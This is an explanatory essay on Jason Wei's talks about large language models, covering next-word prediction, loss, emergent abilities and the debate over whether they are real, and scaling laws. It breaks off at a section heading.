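# Jason Wei's lectures on why large language models work

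## The lectures and the terms they use

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one word at a time. ChatGPT runs on one. Developers make such a model mainly by having it guess the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing and correcting it slightly after each guess. The finished model can translate, do arithmetic and answer exam questions, though nobody taught it these tasks specifically. Between 2022 and 2024 the AI researcher Jason Wei gave about thirty talks, and in the best known of them he asks why this works. He answers with several ideas he calls intuitions: guessing the next word amounts to practising a great many tasks at once, more computing power reliably improves the guesses, and individual abilities can still appear suddenly. Parts of this answer rest on measurement and others are guesswork, as Wei usually acknowledges. He calls his account of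 why bigger models predict better "hand-wavy".

Wei joined Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, in October 2020 and left in February 2023 for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to his curriculum vitae. At Google he was first author of two widely read 2022 papers, one on emergent abilities (abilities found in larger models but not in smaller ones) and one on chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out before its answer). At OpenAI he worked on o1, a model trained to reason in that way. He moved to Meta's new superintelligence lab in July 2025. On November 18, 2026, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced that Wei was joining the company as chief scientist, and Wei confirmed it, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *思维链之父Jason Wei离开Meta，加盟200亿美元AI独角兽* (2026). Mercor supplies AI developers with training data and tests that draw on the knowledge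 of working professionals.

### Next-word prediction and loss

In April 2024 Wei and his OpenAI colleague Hyung Won Chung shared a session at Stanford, recorded as *Jason Wei & Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI*. Wei used the unfinished sentence "Dartmouth students like to ___" as his example. Given those words, a model returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary, from "a" and "aardvark" to "zucchini". "Drink" might get 0.6 and "study" 0.3, with almost nothing for "aardvark". The probabilities add up to 1, so raising one word's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

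If the next word in the training text is "drink", the training procedure changes the model's parameters (the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it, also called weights) so that it would give "drink" a probability slightly above 0.6 in a similar place next time. The procedure then repeats this for each following word. Samuel Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes the same process and compares it to autocomplete. Developers can use so much text because it already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Wei says "word" throughout, but the unit is strictly the token, which may be a word or part of one.

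The score for a guess is the loss, and lower is better. Wei describes it to his audience only in words, as how close the probability of the actual next word comes to 1. The standard formula is the negative natural logarithm:

loss = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. At 0.6 the loss is 0.51, at 0.9 it is 0.11, and at 1 it would be zero. If the next word had been "study", the loss would have been 1.20. A word to which the model gave one chance in ten thousand would have produced a loss of 9.21, so the loss heavily penalizes being confidently wrong. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so adding up the losses gives a score for the entire text.

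A model's reported loss is an average over many tokens, normally from text that researchers kept out of training. Wei likes to ask what happens when a model's loss goes from 4 to 3. Converted back from a logarithm, a loss of 4 means that the right word typically got a probability of about 0.018, while a loss of 3 means about 0.05. A related measure, perplexity, expresses the same uncertainty as a choice among equally likely words, about 55 at a loss of 4 and 20 at a loss of 3.

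Wei's Dartmouth example is slightly simplified. He says the aim is to bring the 0.6 as close as possible to 1, which is true for that one sentence. But if the training text contained ten such sentences, with nothing earlier in the text to tell them apart, and six continued with "drink", three with "study" and one with something else, no model could do better than assign 0.6 to "drink" and 0.3 to "study". Its average loss at that spot could never fall below about 0.9. Language therefore has a minimum loss that no model can beat. Wei agreed when a listener raised this point in his January 2023 lecture for Stanford's CS25, *Emergent Abilities and Scaling in LLMs*. He said there are sometimes two possible next words, though he thought models were still far from the limit.

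### Compute

Wei uses "compute" to mean the number of parameters in the model multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. The actual number of arithmetic operations is about six times that product for the usual kind of model, but this constant factor doesn't change the shape of his curves.

Someone at the January 2023 lecture asked Wei to make 10^24 operations tangible. He guessed that they would take two of Google's "pods" about six weeks, with each pod equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips. He also compared the figure to the mole in chemistry, which teachers tell students not to try to picture.

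The cost of training affects how far the evidence can be trusted. Most of Wei's plots show performance against compute, and each point is a separate finished model, not a stage in one model's training. Few organisations can afford to train even one of the largest models, and nobody trains them repeatedly with one ingredient changed each time, which is the normal way to identify causes. When Google's PaLM model did better than its older LaMDA, Wei's working hypothesis was that PaLM had better data, but he said that the two differed in many ways and that training cost too much for a controlled comparison.

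### Few-shot prompts and BIG-Bench

A model that has had only this training just continues text, so a user has to write a task as an unfinished text. In his talks, Wei usually does this with a few-shot prompt, which gives a few solved examples and then an unsolved case. A prompt for judging film reviews could look like this:

```
A waste of two hours.              => negative
I laughed from start to finish.    => positive
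The cast is superb.                => 
```

The most likely next word after the last arrow is "positive", and the model classifies the review by producing it, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Wei credits the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with pioneering it. In January 2023 he used it to define what having an ability means. A model lacks an ability if it does no better on such prompts than random guessing, which is right about half the time when there are two possible labels.

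The examples might only show the model the format and the permitted labels. In his blog post *Some intuitions about large language models*, Wei cites an experiment that points that way, in which GPT-3 did hardly any worse when the examples had random labels. He contrasts it with a harsher test in which the experimenters flipped the labels, so that praise counted as negative and complaint as positive. If a model uses the pairing of examples with labels, flipping them should lower its score. Small models performed as before, but the scores of the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM and of two large OpenAI models dropped. Wei concludes that language models do use the pairing once they are large enough. That seems right, though the test only covers examples that contradict what large models have already learned. It doesn't show how much of the ordinary benefit of correctly labelled examples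 comes from the pairing and how much from the format.

To see how models did on a wide range of tasks, Wei used BIG-Bench, a crowdsourced collection of about 200 test tasks released in 2022. In one task, the model writes an English sentence in the phonetic alphabet. In another, it reads walking directions ("turn left", "take five steps") and says whether the walker ends up back at the start. In a third, it puts a list of words in alphabetical order. Many tasks are scored by the number of right answers, while the phonetic task is scored by how much the output overlaps with a reference answer. Wei went through 202 tasks and sorted them by how the score changed as models grew. His figures on sudden improvement come from this sorting.

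According to Wei, PaLM beat the average human rater on BIG-Bench within about a year of the benchmark's release. He and his colleagues then chose 23 tasks on which no model had yet done so and named this subset BIG-Bench Hard.

### Reading data by hand

Wei arrives at intuitions by reading the data himself. In 2019 he was trying to build one of the first programs to classify types of lung cancer from images, and he thought he should first be able to do the task himself. His adviser told him that he would need a medical degree and three years of pathology experience. Wei read papers on how to tell the types apart, tried to classify images, and asked pathologists what he had got wrong. He eventually learned to do it, and he says the intuitions he gained led to many papers. In *Intuitions on language models*, his slides for a September 2024 conference talk, he calls looking at data "training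 your biological neural net".

With language models the data is text, and reading it means stopping before a word and asking what one would need to know to guess it. For example, a model that has learned the capital of Azerbaijan will give "Baku" a higher probability after "The capital of Azerbaijan is", and so have a lower loss on that word, than a model that hasn't. After an hour of doing this with a page of ordinary prose, it is hard to think of next-word prediction as trivial. The exercise is also a good, free way to come up with hypotheses.

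Reading a sentence can't show that any particular model has learned the fact in it, though. A model might get "Baku" right because that exact sentence appeared many times in its training text, and then fail when someone asks the question the other way round. Reading also doesn't show how common a kind of sentence is. In January 2023, a student asked whether chain of thought worked because of the number of reasoning examples in the training data. Wei answered that the number was hard to measure and that he didn't think anyone had measured it. The examples also depend on who picks them. Wei admits that his are tidy, and he balances them with untidy ones in which the next word is a comma or is almost impossible to guess.

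In the lung cancer story, Wei had pathologists to tell him when he was wrong, but someone reading a training corpus has nobody to do that. The nearest substitute is an experiment on actual models. Wei does not discuss this difference.

At the end of the April 2024 talk, Wei also recommends experiments that plot scaling curves. Suppose a researcher trains a model further on a collection of examples and it beats the baseline. That gives two points on the curve, which are little evidence of whether more examples would be worth collecting. The researcher can then repeat the training with half the examples. If the result is nearly as good, the curve has flattened and half the collecting effort was wasted. If it is much worse, more data will probably help.

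### The versions

Wei lists 28 talks between January 2022 and November 2024, and his curriculum vitae adds one from September 2023. Much of the material recurs, so a few versions are enough to follow how his thinking changed. He gave two of these at Stanford CS25, a seminar on transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. The second is on the seminar's spring 2024 schedule. The last version, *Scaling Paradigms for Large Language Models* at Princeton University, is from November 2024. The blog post is undated, but its position among his other posts places it between May 2023 and May 2024.

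| Date | Version | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| January 24, 2023 | Stanford lecture | Emergent abilities; chain of thought |
| Between May 2023 and May 2024 | Blog post | Six intuitions: many tasks, in-context learning, time to think, scaling, sudden gains on single tasks, learning from examples only in large models |
| April 11, 2024 | Stanford lecture with Chung | Three intuitions: many tasks, scaling, sudden gains on single tasks |
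| September 2024 | AI Conference slides, San Francisco | The same three, with remarks on how AI research has changed |
| November 21, 2024 | Princeton lecture | Two ways of scaling: next-word prediction, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) on chains of thought |

The transcripts of the Stanford lectures are machine-made and get some names wrong. For example, Joe Biden's first wife, Neilia Hunter, appears as "Amelia". Where the transcripts and the September slides differ, the slides are more reliable.

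The third intuition in Wei's blog post is "Give language models time to think", meaning that some words take real work to arrive at and a model should get room to do that work before it answers. He had said nearly the same in January 2023, when he said it would be unfair to give someone a maths question and demand the answer within half a second. Yet the idea is missing from his three intuitions in April and September 2024, even though The AI Conference's page, *Jason Wei*, had advertised six intuitions for the September talk. By November it was central. Wei spent part of 2024 working on o1, a model built around this idea, and that may have made him reluctant to discuss it before OpenAI did, or he may have been short of time, since the April talk ran to about half an hour.

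## 2022 to 2023: abilities found only in larger models

Wei began his January 2023 lecture for Stanford CS25 by explaining that larger models have lower loss, by an amount that researchers can forecast. He said that performance on single tasks can behave quite differently. Wei, Tay and colleagues had named this phenomenon in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which calls an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Wei illustrated it with an example from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which a little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it, packed densely, produces a nuclear reaction.

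### The exam plot

Wei's main example was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. Models trained with up to about 10^22 operations scored no higher. Wei said all three model families on his plot did much better at 10^24. In the 2022 paper, the successful models used 3 to 5 × 10^23 operations, which Wei rounded up in the lecture.

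The plot has very few points in the range where the scores rise. In the Gopher family, from Google's sister company DeepMind, the second-largest model has 7 billion parameters and the largest has 280 billion, with about 43 times the training compute. In DeepMind's Chinchilla family, the largest model used about 66 times the training compute of the second-largest. Neither family has a model in between, so the scores are about equally consistent with a sudden jump and a steady climb across the gap. Still, the smaller models' scores alone gave no reason to expect the larger ones to pass.

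GPT-3's results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, had already misled people. GPT-3 did no better than chance in the one-shot setting. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance without that redesign, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. Wei told the Stanford audience that emergence is "an implicit argument for why we should keep scaling up language models". This argument is looser than the one from loss, because past surprises give a reason to expect more of them but don't indicate which or when, while a fitted loss curve predicts the next model's loss.

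Wei added that the thresholds aren't fixed. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not, even though PaLM used less training compute. He guessed that PaLM's better data was the reason, and described a small controlled experiment to support this. His team trained small models from scratch and varied only how often certain verbs appeared in the text. The more often a verb appeared, the fewer mistakes the models made in matching it to a singular or plural subject. He also pointed out that developers can train a small model directly on a behaviour they have seen in a large one. But they have to know which behaviour they want, and a large model may show behaviours that nobody thought to ask for.

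Size might even be the wrong variable to plot abilities against. Wei said researchers at DeepMind would call parameters and compute proxies for a model's quality, which they would measure by its perplexity on held-out text. Plots against size and plots against perplexity looked much alike for the models of the time, but he expected them to diverge once better data and algorithms produced small models that predict text well.

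### Sorting BIG-Bench

How common are such jumps? Wei gives this breakdown of 202 BIG-Bench tasks in his September 2024 slides:

| What happens to accuracy as models grow | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Near chance at first, then rises (emergent) | 33% |
| Rises smoothly | 29% |
| Stays flat | 22% |
| Shows no correlation with scale | 13% |
| Gets worse | 2.5% |

The last row covers five tasks. A score can fall when, for example, a medium-sized model gives the correct version of a famous quotation after the prompt asked it to repeat a wrong one.

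The sorting involves judgement. For the 2022 paper, two authors went through 210 tasks by hand and agreed on every task they labelled emergent, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that "near-random" is "potentially subjective". They also found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were especially prone to jumps. Arithmetic, the source of some of the earliest examples, had a fairly low share of emergent tasks. Performance was flat on 8 of the 13 visual reasoning tasks, as one would expect of models that read only text.

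The September slides also give an example of a jump on a single task. The prompt asks for a Spanish translation of "I like to play soccer and tennis". Two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, repeat the English sentence. The next size up, curie, answers "Me gusta jugar al fútbol y al tenis". The task's metric measures overlap with a reference translation, so the score goes from zero to high in one step. In Wei's words, curie "suddenly figures out to translate and not repeat".

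But the outputs don't show how sudden the change inside the models was. Suppose each model can either copy or translate, and the probability of translating is 0.2 in the first, 0.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third. A program that always prints the likelier continuation would copy with the first two models and translate with the third, even though the probability rose by the same amount each time.

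### The "mirage" objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turn this kind of suspicion into a model with numbers. They assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative

The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−loss), which also rises smoothly. Now let the test demand an exact match on an answer of k tokens. If the tokens are independent, the chance of success is

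accuracy ≈ p^k

For a ten-token answer this gives:

| Probability per token (p) | Exact match (p^10) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The right-hand column improves at the same rate as p, while the middle column looks like an ability switching on. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will probably score zero on 200 questions. Multiple-choice scoring also distorts the results, because the score for a question jumps from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes more probable than the most probable wrong one. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that real tokens aren't independent, but the curves they get by assuming independence look very similar to the published ones.

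They then tested the idea on GPT-3-family models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, scores on longer answers jumped sharply as model size increased. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would need correcting, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match.

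For BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues used Wei's own annotations and found that over 92% of the emergent cases were scored with one of two all-or-nothing metrics, exact string match or multiple-choice grade. How much this counts against emergence depends on what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, since a metric used for most tasks will be used for most of the emergent ones too. The retest of LaMDA is better evidence. They took tasks on which LaMDA seemed to jump and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps by changing the metric. Small image networks that improve steadily at reading single handwritten digits seem to acquire the skill abruptly if credit requires a whole set of digits to be right.

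A search through BIG-Bench should also turn up some jumps by chance, because it has at least 220 tasks, around 40 metrics and ten model families to combine. (The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million, but those figures multiply to 88,000.) Schaeffer and colleagues claim that the published examples of emergent abilities may well be artefacts, but they don't say that language models can't have such abilities.

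### Wei's reply

Wei and his critics agreed on some of this. The 2022 paper had already reported that on six emergent tasks the loss improved while the score was still near chance, and a listener at the January lecture had asked about partial credit. In May 2023, Wei responded to the critics' interpretation of these facts in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*.

Wei first argued that somebody who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to show whether the model can add. He also denied that smooth metrics always remove the jump. In the phonetic alphabet task, the loss itself has a large kink, and several BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same threshold as the strict metric. He more or less agreed with the objection that the curve would look continuous if somebody trained models of enough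 intermediate sizes. But it would still be flat for a long stretch before rising, and nobody could tell from the flat part where the rise would begin.

His most important point was that a smooth substitute metric would matter a great deal if it let researchers use small models to predict a large model's exact-match score. He wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, but Wei said other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

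The two sides mainly disagree about whether emergent abilities can be predicted. In the abstract of a talk at Dartmouth that same month, *Scaling unlocks emergent abilities in language models*, Wei (2023) treats unpredictability as following from the definition, because if small models lack an ability, extrapolating their performance can't reveal it. The p^10 example shows that this doesn't follow, since a score can stay at zero while another measurement of the same models makes it possible to predict exactly how the score will change. Whether such a measurement exists for real tasks is an empirical question, as Wei said in his reply.

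### Attempts at prediction

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed the suggestion to plot abilities against loss. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores rose as soon as loss began to fall. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and school mathematics problems in both languages), every model stayed near chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

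On the two exam benchmarks, the threshold also appeared when the metric was the probability of the right answer, which stayed at the guessing level until the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. A model can therefore improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without knowing more about the subject. That may weaken the LaMDA retest, which relied on the Brier score. The number 2.2 doesn't apply to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer splits it. Finding a threshold on these four datasets also doesn't make it possible to predict where the next one will be.

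Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to find thresholds in advance. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, lets weaker models get off the floor on that task, and more examples move the starting point to weaker models still. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Take saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model from different stages of its training, all of them at or near chance on the task.
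2. Fine-tune each one on different amounts of task data.
3. For each amount of data, find the loss at which performance starts to rise.
4. Fit a curve to these points and extend it down to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt.

The result is a predicted loss at which an ordinary, prompted model should begin to succeed. Snell and colleagues checked the predictions against models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and they came within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks. They measured how early the method works by leaving out the better-trained versions. It could predict ahead by a factor of 4.3 in compute on MMLU, 3.9 on school mathematics, 2.3 on judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 on common-sense questions.

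So Wei's remark that nobody had predicted a jump is out of date, but barely. The largest step in the GPT-3 family, from 13 to 175 billion parameters, was about 14-fold in compute, too large for a forecast with a fourfold lead to reach. The four jumps were also known before Snell and colleagues predicted them. The paper's one real forecast is that models like Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at around 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), and Snell and colleagues had no such model to check it on. They also found, as Wei had argued, that performance on MMLU and the common-sense benchmark still jumps under a continuous metric.

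Performance on downstream tasks is much harder to predict than loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues investigated why, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They started with the log-probability that a model assigns to the right answer among all possible continuations. On one science benchmark, this correlated strongly with compute for about 90% of the questions. The share dropped to 40% when they counted only the probability on the listed options, as a multiple-choice test does, and fell further when they scored answers as simply right or wrong.

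To predict a model's score on multiple-choice questions, a researcher has to predict the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose the right answer's probability doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 as a model grows, while one wrong option's rises from 0.005 to 0.03. The model has improved by the measure that scaling laws track, but it now gets the question wrong. Using the Brier score, a continuous metric, didn't restore predictability either. This fits poorly with the 2023 paper, which shares three authors with this one and had described performance under continuous metrics as smooth and predictable.

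*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often task scores follow a simple curve. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Wei's figure was 29%, though the tasks, models and criteria all differ. The other 28 tasks did not all improve in sudden jumps. Some got worse, some rose and fell, and others were noisy or had no trend. A task's category can also depend on the experimental set-up. Scores on one common-sense benchmark rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. This is evidence against treating "emergent" as a fixed property of a task, although Wei's table is easy to read that way.

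In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the Pythia models, a research family with many saved stages of training. They tested five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, each in ten versions with different random starting weights. One task was to continue a repeating sequence of numbers. Some of the small versions learned it and others of the same size never did, while all ten versions succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

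The change was abrupt even in the probability of the correct token, which is a continuous measure. It coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when predicting the next one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the improvement. This is good evidence that some jumps are real events in training. But the tasks are tiny and the study mostly uses a single prompt for each, so it can't show that exam scores or arithmetic work the same way.

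Each point in Wei's plots is one finished model. If luck in the starting weights decides whether a model near the threshold acquires an ability, a second training run could have put the threshold somewhere else. A larger model would then have better odds of acquiring the ability before training ends, but there would be no critical size at which the ability appears. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested and cites the 2023 critique.

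### Learning from examples in the prompt

Wei's sixth intuition applies the idea of emergence to in-context learning. He bases it on two experiments that put wrong labels on the examples in a prompt. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues found that GPT-3 still performed well with random labels. In 2023, Wei and his colleagues found that only large models followed flipped labels.

The two results can be reconciled. GPT-3 has already learned from its training text that "a waste of two hours" is a complaint, so it can label the review correctly whether or not the examples in the prompt are right. Random labels test whether the examples add anything to what the model has already learned, while flipped labels test whether the examples can override it. Overriding is harder because a model that can learn a new pairing from a prompt might still fail to drop an old one.

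Size may not fully explain which models follow flipped labels, either. The two OpenAI models that did so, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, had further training that the original GPT-3 lacked. The "mirage" objection also applies here, because accuracy depends only on the label a model ranks first. A small model's probabilities might shift towards the flipped labels without changing its top choice or its score. Some uses of the prompt also don't need a large model. The 160-million-parameter models in the 2026 study could continue a repeating sequence they had just been shown, though this didn't require them to override anything they had learned earlier.

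## 2023 to 2024: next-word prediction as learning many tasks

Emergence is a pattern in test scores and doesn't explain why a program trained to guess words can translate or add at all. Wei explains this at the start of his blog post and both of his main talks of 2024 by describing next-word prediction on a large body of text as "massively multi-task learning". In multi-task learning, researchers normally pick several tasks and train one model on all of them. In Wei's view, ordinary text already contains the tasks, so nobody has to pick them.

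The examples in Wei's September 2024 slides run roughly like this:

| Task | Text | Likelier word | Less likely word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | In my free time, I like to ___ | code | banana |
| World knowledge | The capital of Azerbaijan is ___ | Baku | London |
| Sentiment analysis | I was on the edge of my seat. The movie was ___ | good | bad |
| Translation | The word for "pretty" in Spanish is ___ | bonita | hola |
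| Spatial reasoning | Iroh makes tea in the kitchen. Zuko, standing next to him, left the ___ | kitchen | store |
| Arithmetic | 3 + 8 + 4 = ___ | 15 | 11 |

A model lowers its loss by giving the likelier word a higher probability, so training favours learning any task that helps it do that. Wei estimates that there are millions of such tasks.

For an untidy example, Wei goes through a sentence from Joe Biden's Wikipedia page one word at a time. He labels predicting "Hunter" after "Biden married Neilia" as world knowledge. The next token is a comma, so the task is "comma prediction". Then come "a" (grammar) and "student", which the slides label "impossible?". In his Stanford session with Chung, Wei said he didn't know what task this last one was, since the word could just as well have been "woman".

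*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 GPT-2 paper by Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, presented this idea before Wei's talks. They collected about 8 million web pages and noticed that the text contained demonstrations of tasks, such as English phrases followed by their French translations. They guessed that a large enough model would learn to do these tasks because doing so helps predict the text. To test this on summarizing, they added "TL;DR:", which internet users write before a summary, to the end of news articles and let GPT-2 continue. The summaries were poor and barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. But the score dropped by 6.4 points without the cue, so GPT-2 had learned something about the cue's purpose.

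### What counts as a task

Wei mostly attached these task labels to the text afterwards, rather than finding the tasks in the models. He takes a sentence, looks at the next word and names the skill a person might use to guess it. This works for any sentence, and there is also a label for cases where no skill comes to mind, so the description can't really be wrong.

Saying that models acquire the skills in the left-hand column is a claim that could be wrong. In his blog post, Wei claims strongly that next-word prediction "forces the model to learn a lot of tasks", but his examples don't require those skills. The story about Iroh and Zuko mentions only one place, the kitchen, so a model can get the answer right by repeating the last place name, without tracking where anyone is. A model can also memorize "3 + 8 + 4 = 15". The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the right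 word, regardless of how the model arrives at it.

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the pseudonymous blogger nost pointed out that people also write down wrong answers. If the arithmetic paper belongs to a struggling pupil, the best prediction after "3 + 8 + 4 =" might be 14. Training rewards a model for predicting what a particular writer would put, which is a different task from finding the right answer, though the two usually give the same result. When a larger model scores higher on a few-shot prompt, it may have improved at the task or only at working out which task is intended. nost noted that on most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned on each task.

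nost also predicted that larger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. That forecast has aged badly (by the time the post appeared, nost no longer fully stood by it). The point about what prompts measure has aged much better.

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on whether models learn the task or the text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of problems that required the same procedure but differed in how common the text was. When decoding a simple letter-substitution cipher, GPT-4 got 51% right if the decoded message was a likely sequence of words and 13% if it was an unlikely one. Favoring likely words helps when the input is unclear, as with bad handwriting, but a cipher has only one right answer. A program that had learned "decoding" as Wei's table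 suggests would do equally well on both kinds of message.

The same group repeated the test in 2024 on o1, which had extra training in reasoning. Its accuracy was much higher, but still ranged from 92% on the most likely messages to 47% on the least likely. Models have improved a lot since, so these percentages are surely out of date, but they show that for several years, models that learned a task learned it best on familiar text.

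### Can the training method itself get in the way?

A well-known complaint about models that write one token at a time is that they accumulate errors. If each token is right with probability 0.99 and the errors are independent, only 37% of 100-token texts will be free of errors. The usual reply is that a model can correct its mistakes later in the text.

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argued, by contrast, that training on the next token can stop a model from learning even an easy task. Their example is a star-shaped map, with several paths leading out from a central point. The model gets the centre, a goal at the end of one path and a shuffled list of the links, and has to write out the path to that goal.

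Only the first step involves a choice, and anyone can find the right one by tracing the links back from the goal to the centre. But during training, the model sees the correct earlier steps when it predicts each later one. To predict the fourth step, it only has to look up which link begins at the third. Once it learns this shortcut, it can predict nearly every token, and almost nothing in the training signal teaches it to trace back from the goal. It ends up guessing the first step, so with five paths it succeeds one time in five.

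The models learned the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan had them write the path backwards. In some settings, it also helped to hide the earlier steps during training, so that the models had to predict the whole path at once. The models were therefore big enough for the task, and had failed because of how they were trained.

It is less clear how much this matters for real language models. Arvid Frydenlund showed in 2025 that ordinary models of this type can solve the map task after modest changes to the training, and traced much of the difficulty to the task being so minimal that it can't be learned in parts, which is rarely true of real text. Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhyming verse, represented possible rhyme words before it began a line, and that altering those representations changed the line. So a model that produces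 one token at a time can look ahead, although Claude had also been trained in ways other than next-word prediction. But Nagarajan and colleagues reported that year that small models gave more varied and original answers to open-ended puzzles when they learned to predict several tokens together. Next-word prediction seems to work better for some tasks than others, and Wei's table lists only its successes.

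### Scaling laws

Wei's next claim is that more compute reliably lowers the loss. He credits it to Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, whose *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted a power law. For models of the best size for their budget, it is approximately

loss = (C₀/C)^0.05

where C is compute and C₀ is a constant. On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. Wei stresses that the line covers seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million, so it would be surprising if it broke just beyond the last point. He also cites GPT-4, whose loss OpenAI predicted from models with as little as one ten-thousandth of its compute.

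The loss does fall "reliably" with more compute, but the small exponent makes the fall very slow. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Wei's favourite example, an improvement from 4 to 3, takes (4/3)^20, or about 315, times the compute. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

Nor can the line go on for ever, because it heads towards zero and language has a minimum loss above zero. Kaplan and colleagues said so themselves. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind built the minimum into their 2022 revision, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. From more than 400 training runs they fitted

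loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the floor, the second is the loss due to limited size and the third is the loss due to limited data. Here is what the formula gives for DeepMind's two best-known models of the time:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total with floor |
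|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.936 |

Chinchilla is a quarter of the size of Gopher and was trained with a similar amount of compute, but it performed better, including on MMLU, where it scored 67.5% against Gopher's 60%. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute on bigger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about the same factor, roughly three.

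The general claim held up, but the practical advice drawn from it was wrong for two years. The fitted constants are also uncertain. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted part of the DeepMind data in 2024, the estimated minimum loss rose from 1.69 to 1.82, a bigger change than the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

### Two guesses at the cause

Nobody has a settled explanation for why scaling works, as Wei acknowledges. His first guess is that a small model has room for only so many facts and so stores mostly common ones, while a large model can also store facts that rarely come up. His second is that a small model that still gets grammar wrong gains most from learning simple correlations between words, and only a large one has capacity left over for the complicated rules that a maths problem needs. When a listener asked what in the model was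 responsible, Wei suggested that more layers allow more complex functions and that more breadth leaves room for more facts.

Later experiments support the guess about memory. Using invented biographies, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in 2024 that models of many sizes could store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter if each fact appeared often enough in training. Storage capacity therefore grows roughly in proportion to model size.

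Both guesses concern the size of the model, but Wei's horizontal axis is size times data. By the DeepMind formula, limited data accounts for most of the avoidable loss in both Gopher and Chinchilla. The guesses could easily be extended to data, since a rare fact must appear in the training text before any model can store it, but Wei doesn't do this. His guesses also don't explain why the curve should be a power law, since any explanation in which bigger models know more would also fit a curve that bends slightly differently.

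### The weighted sum

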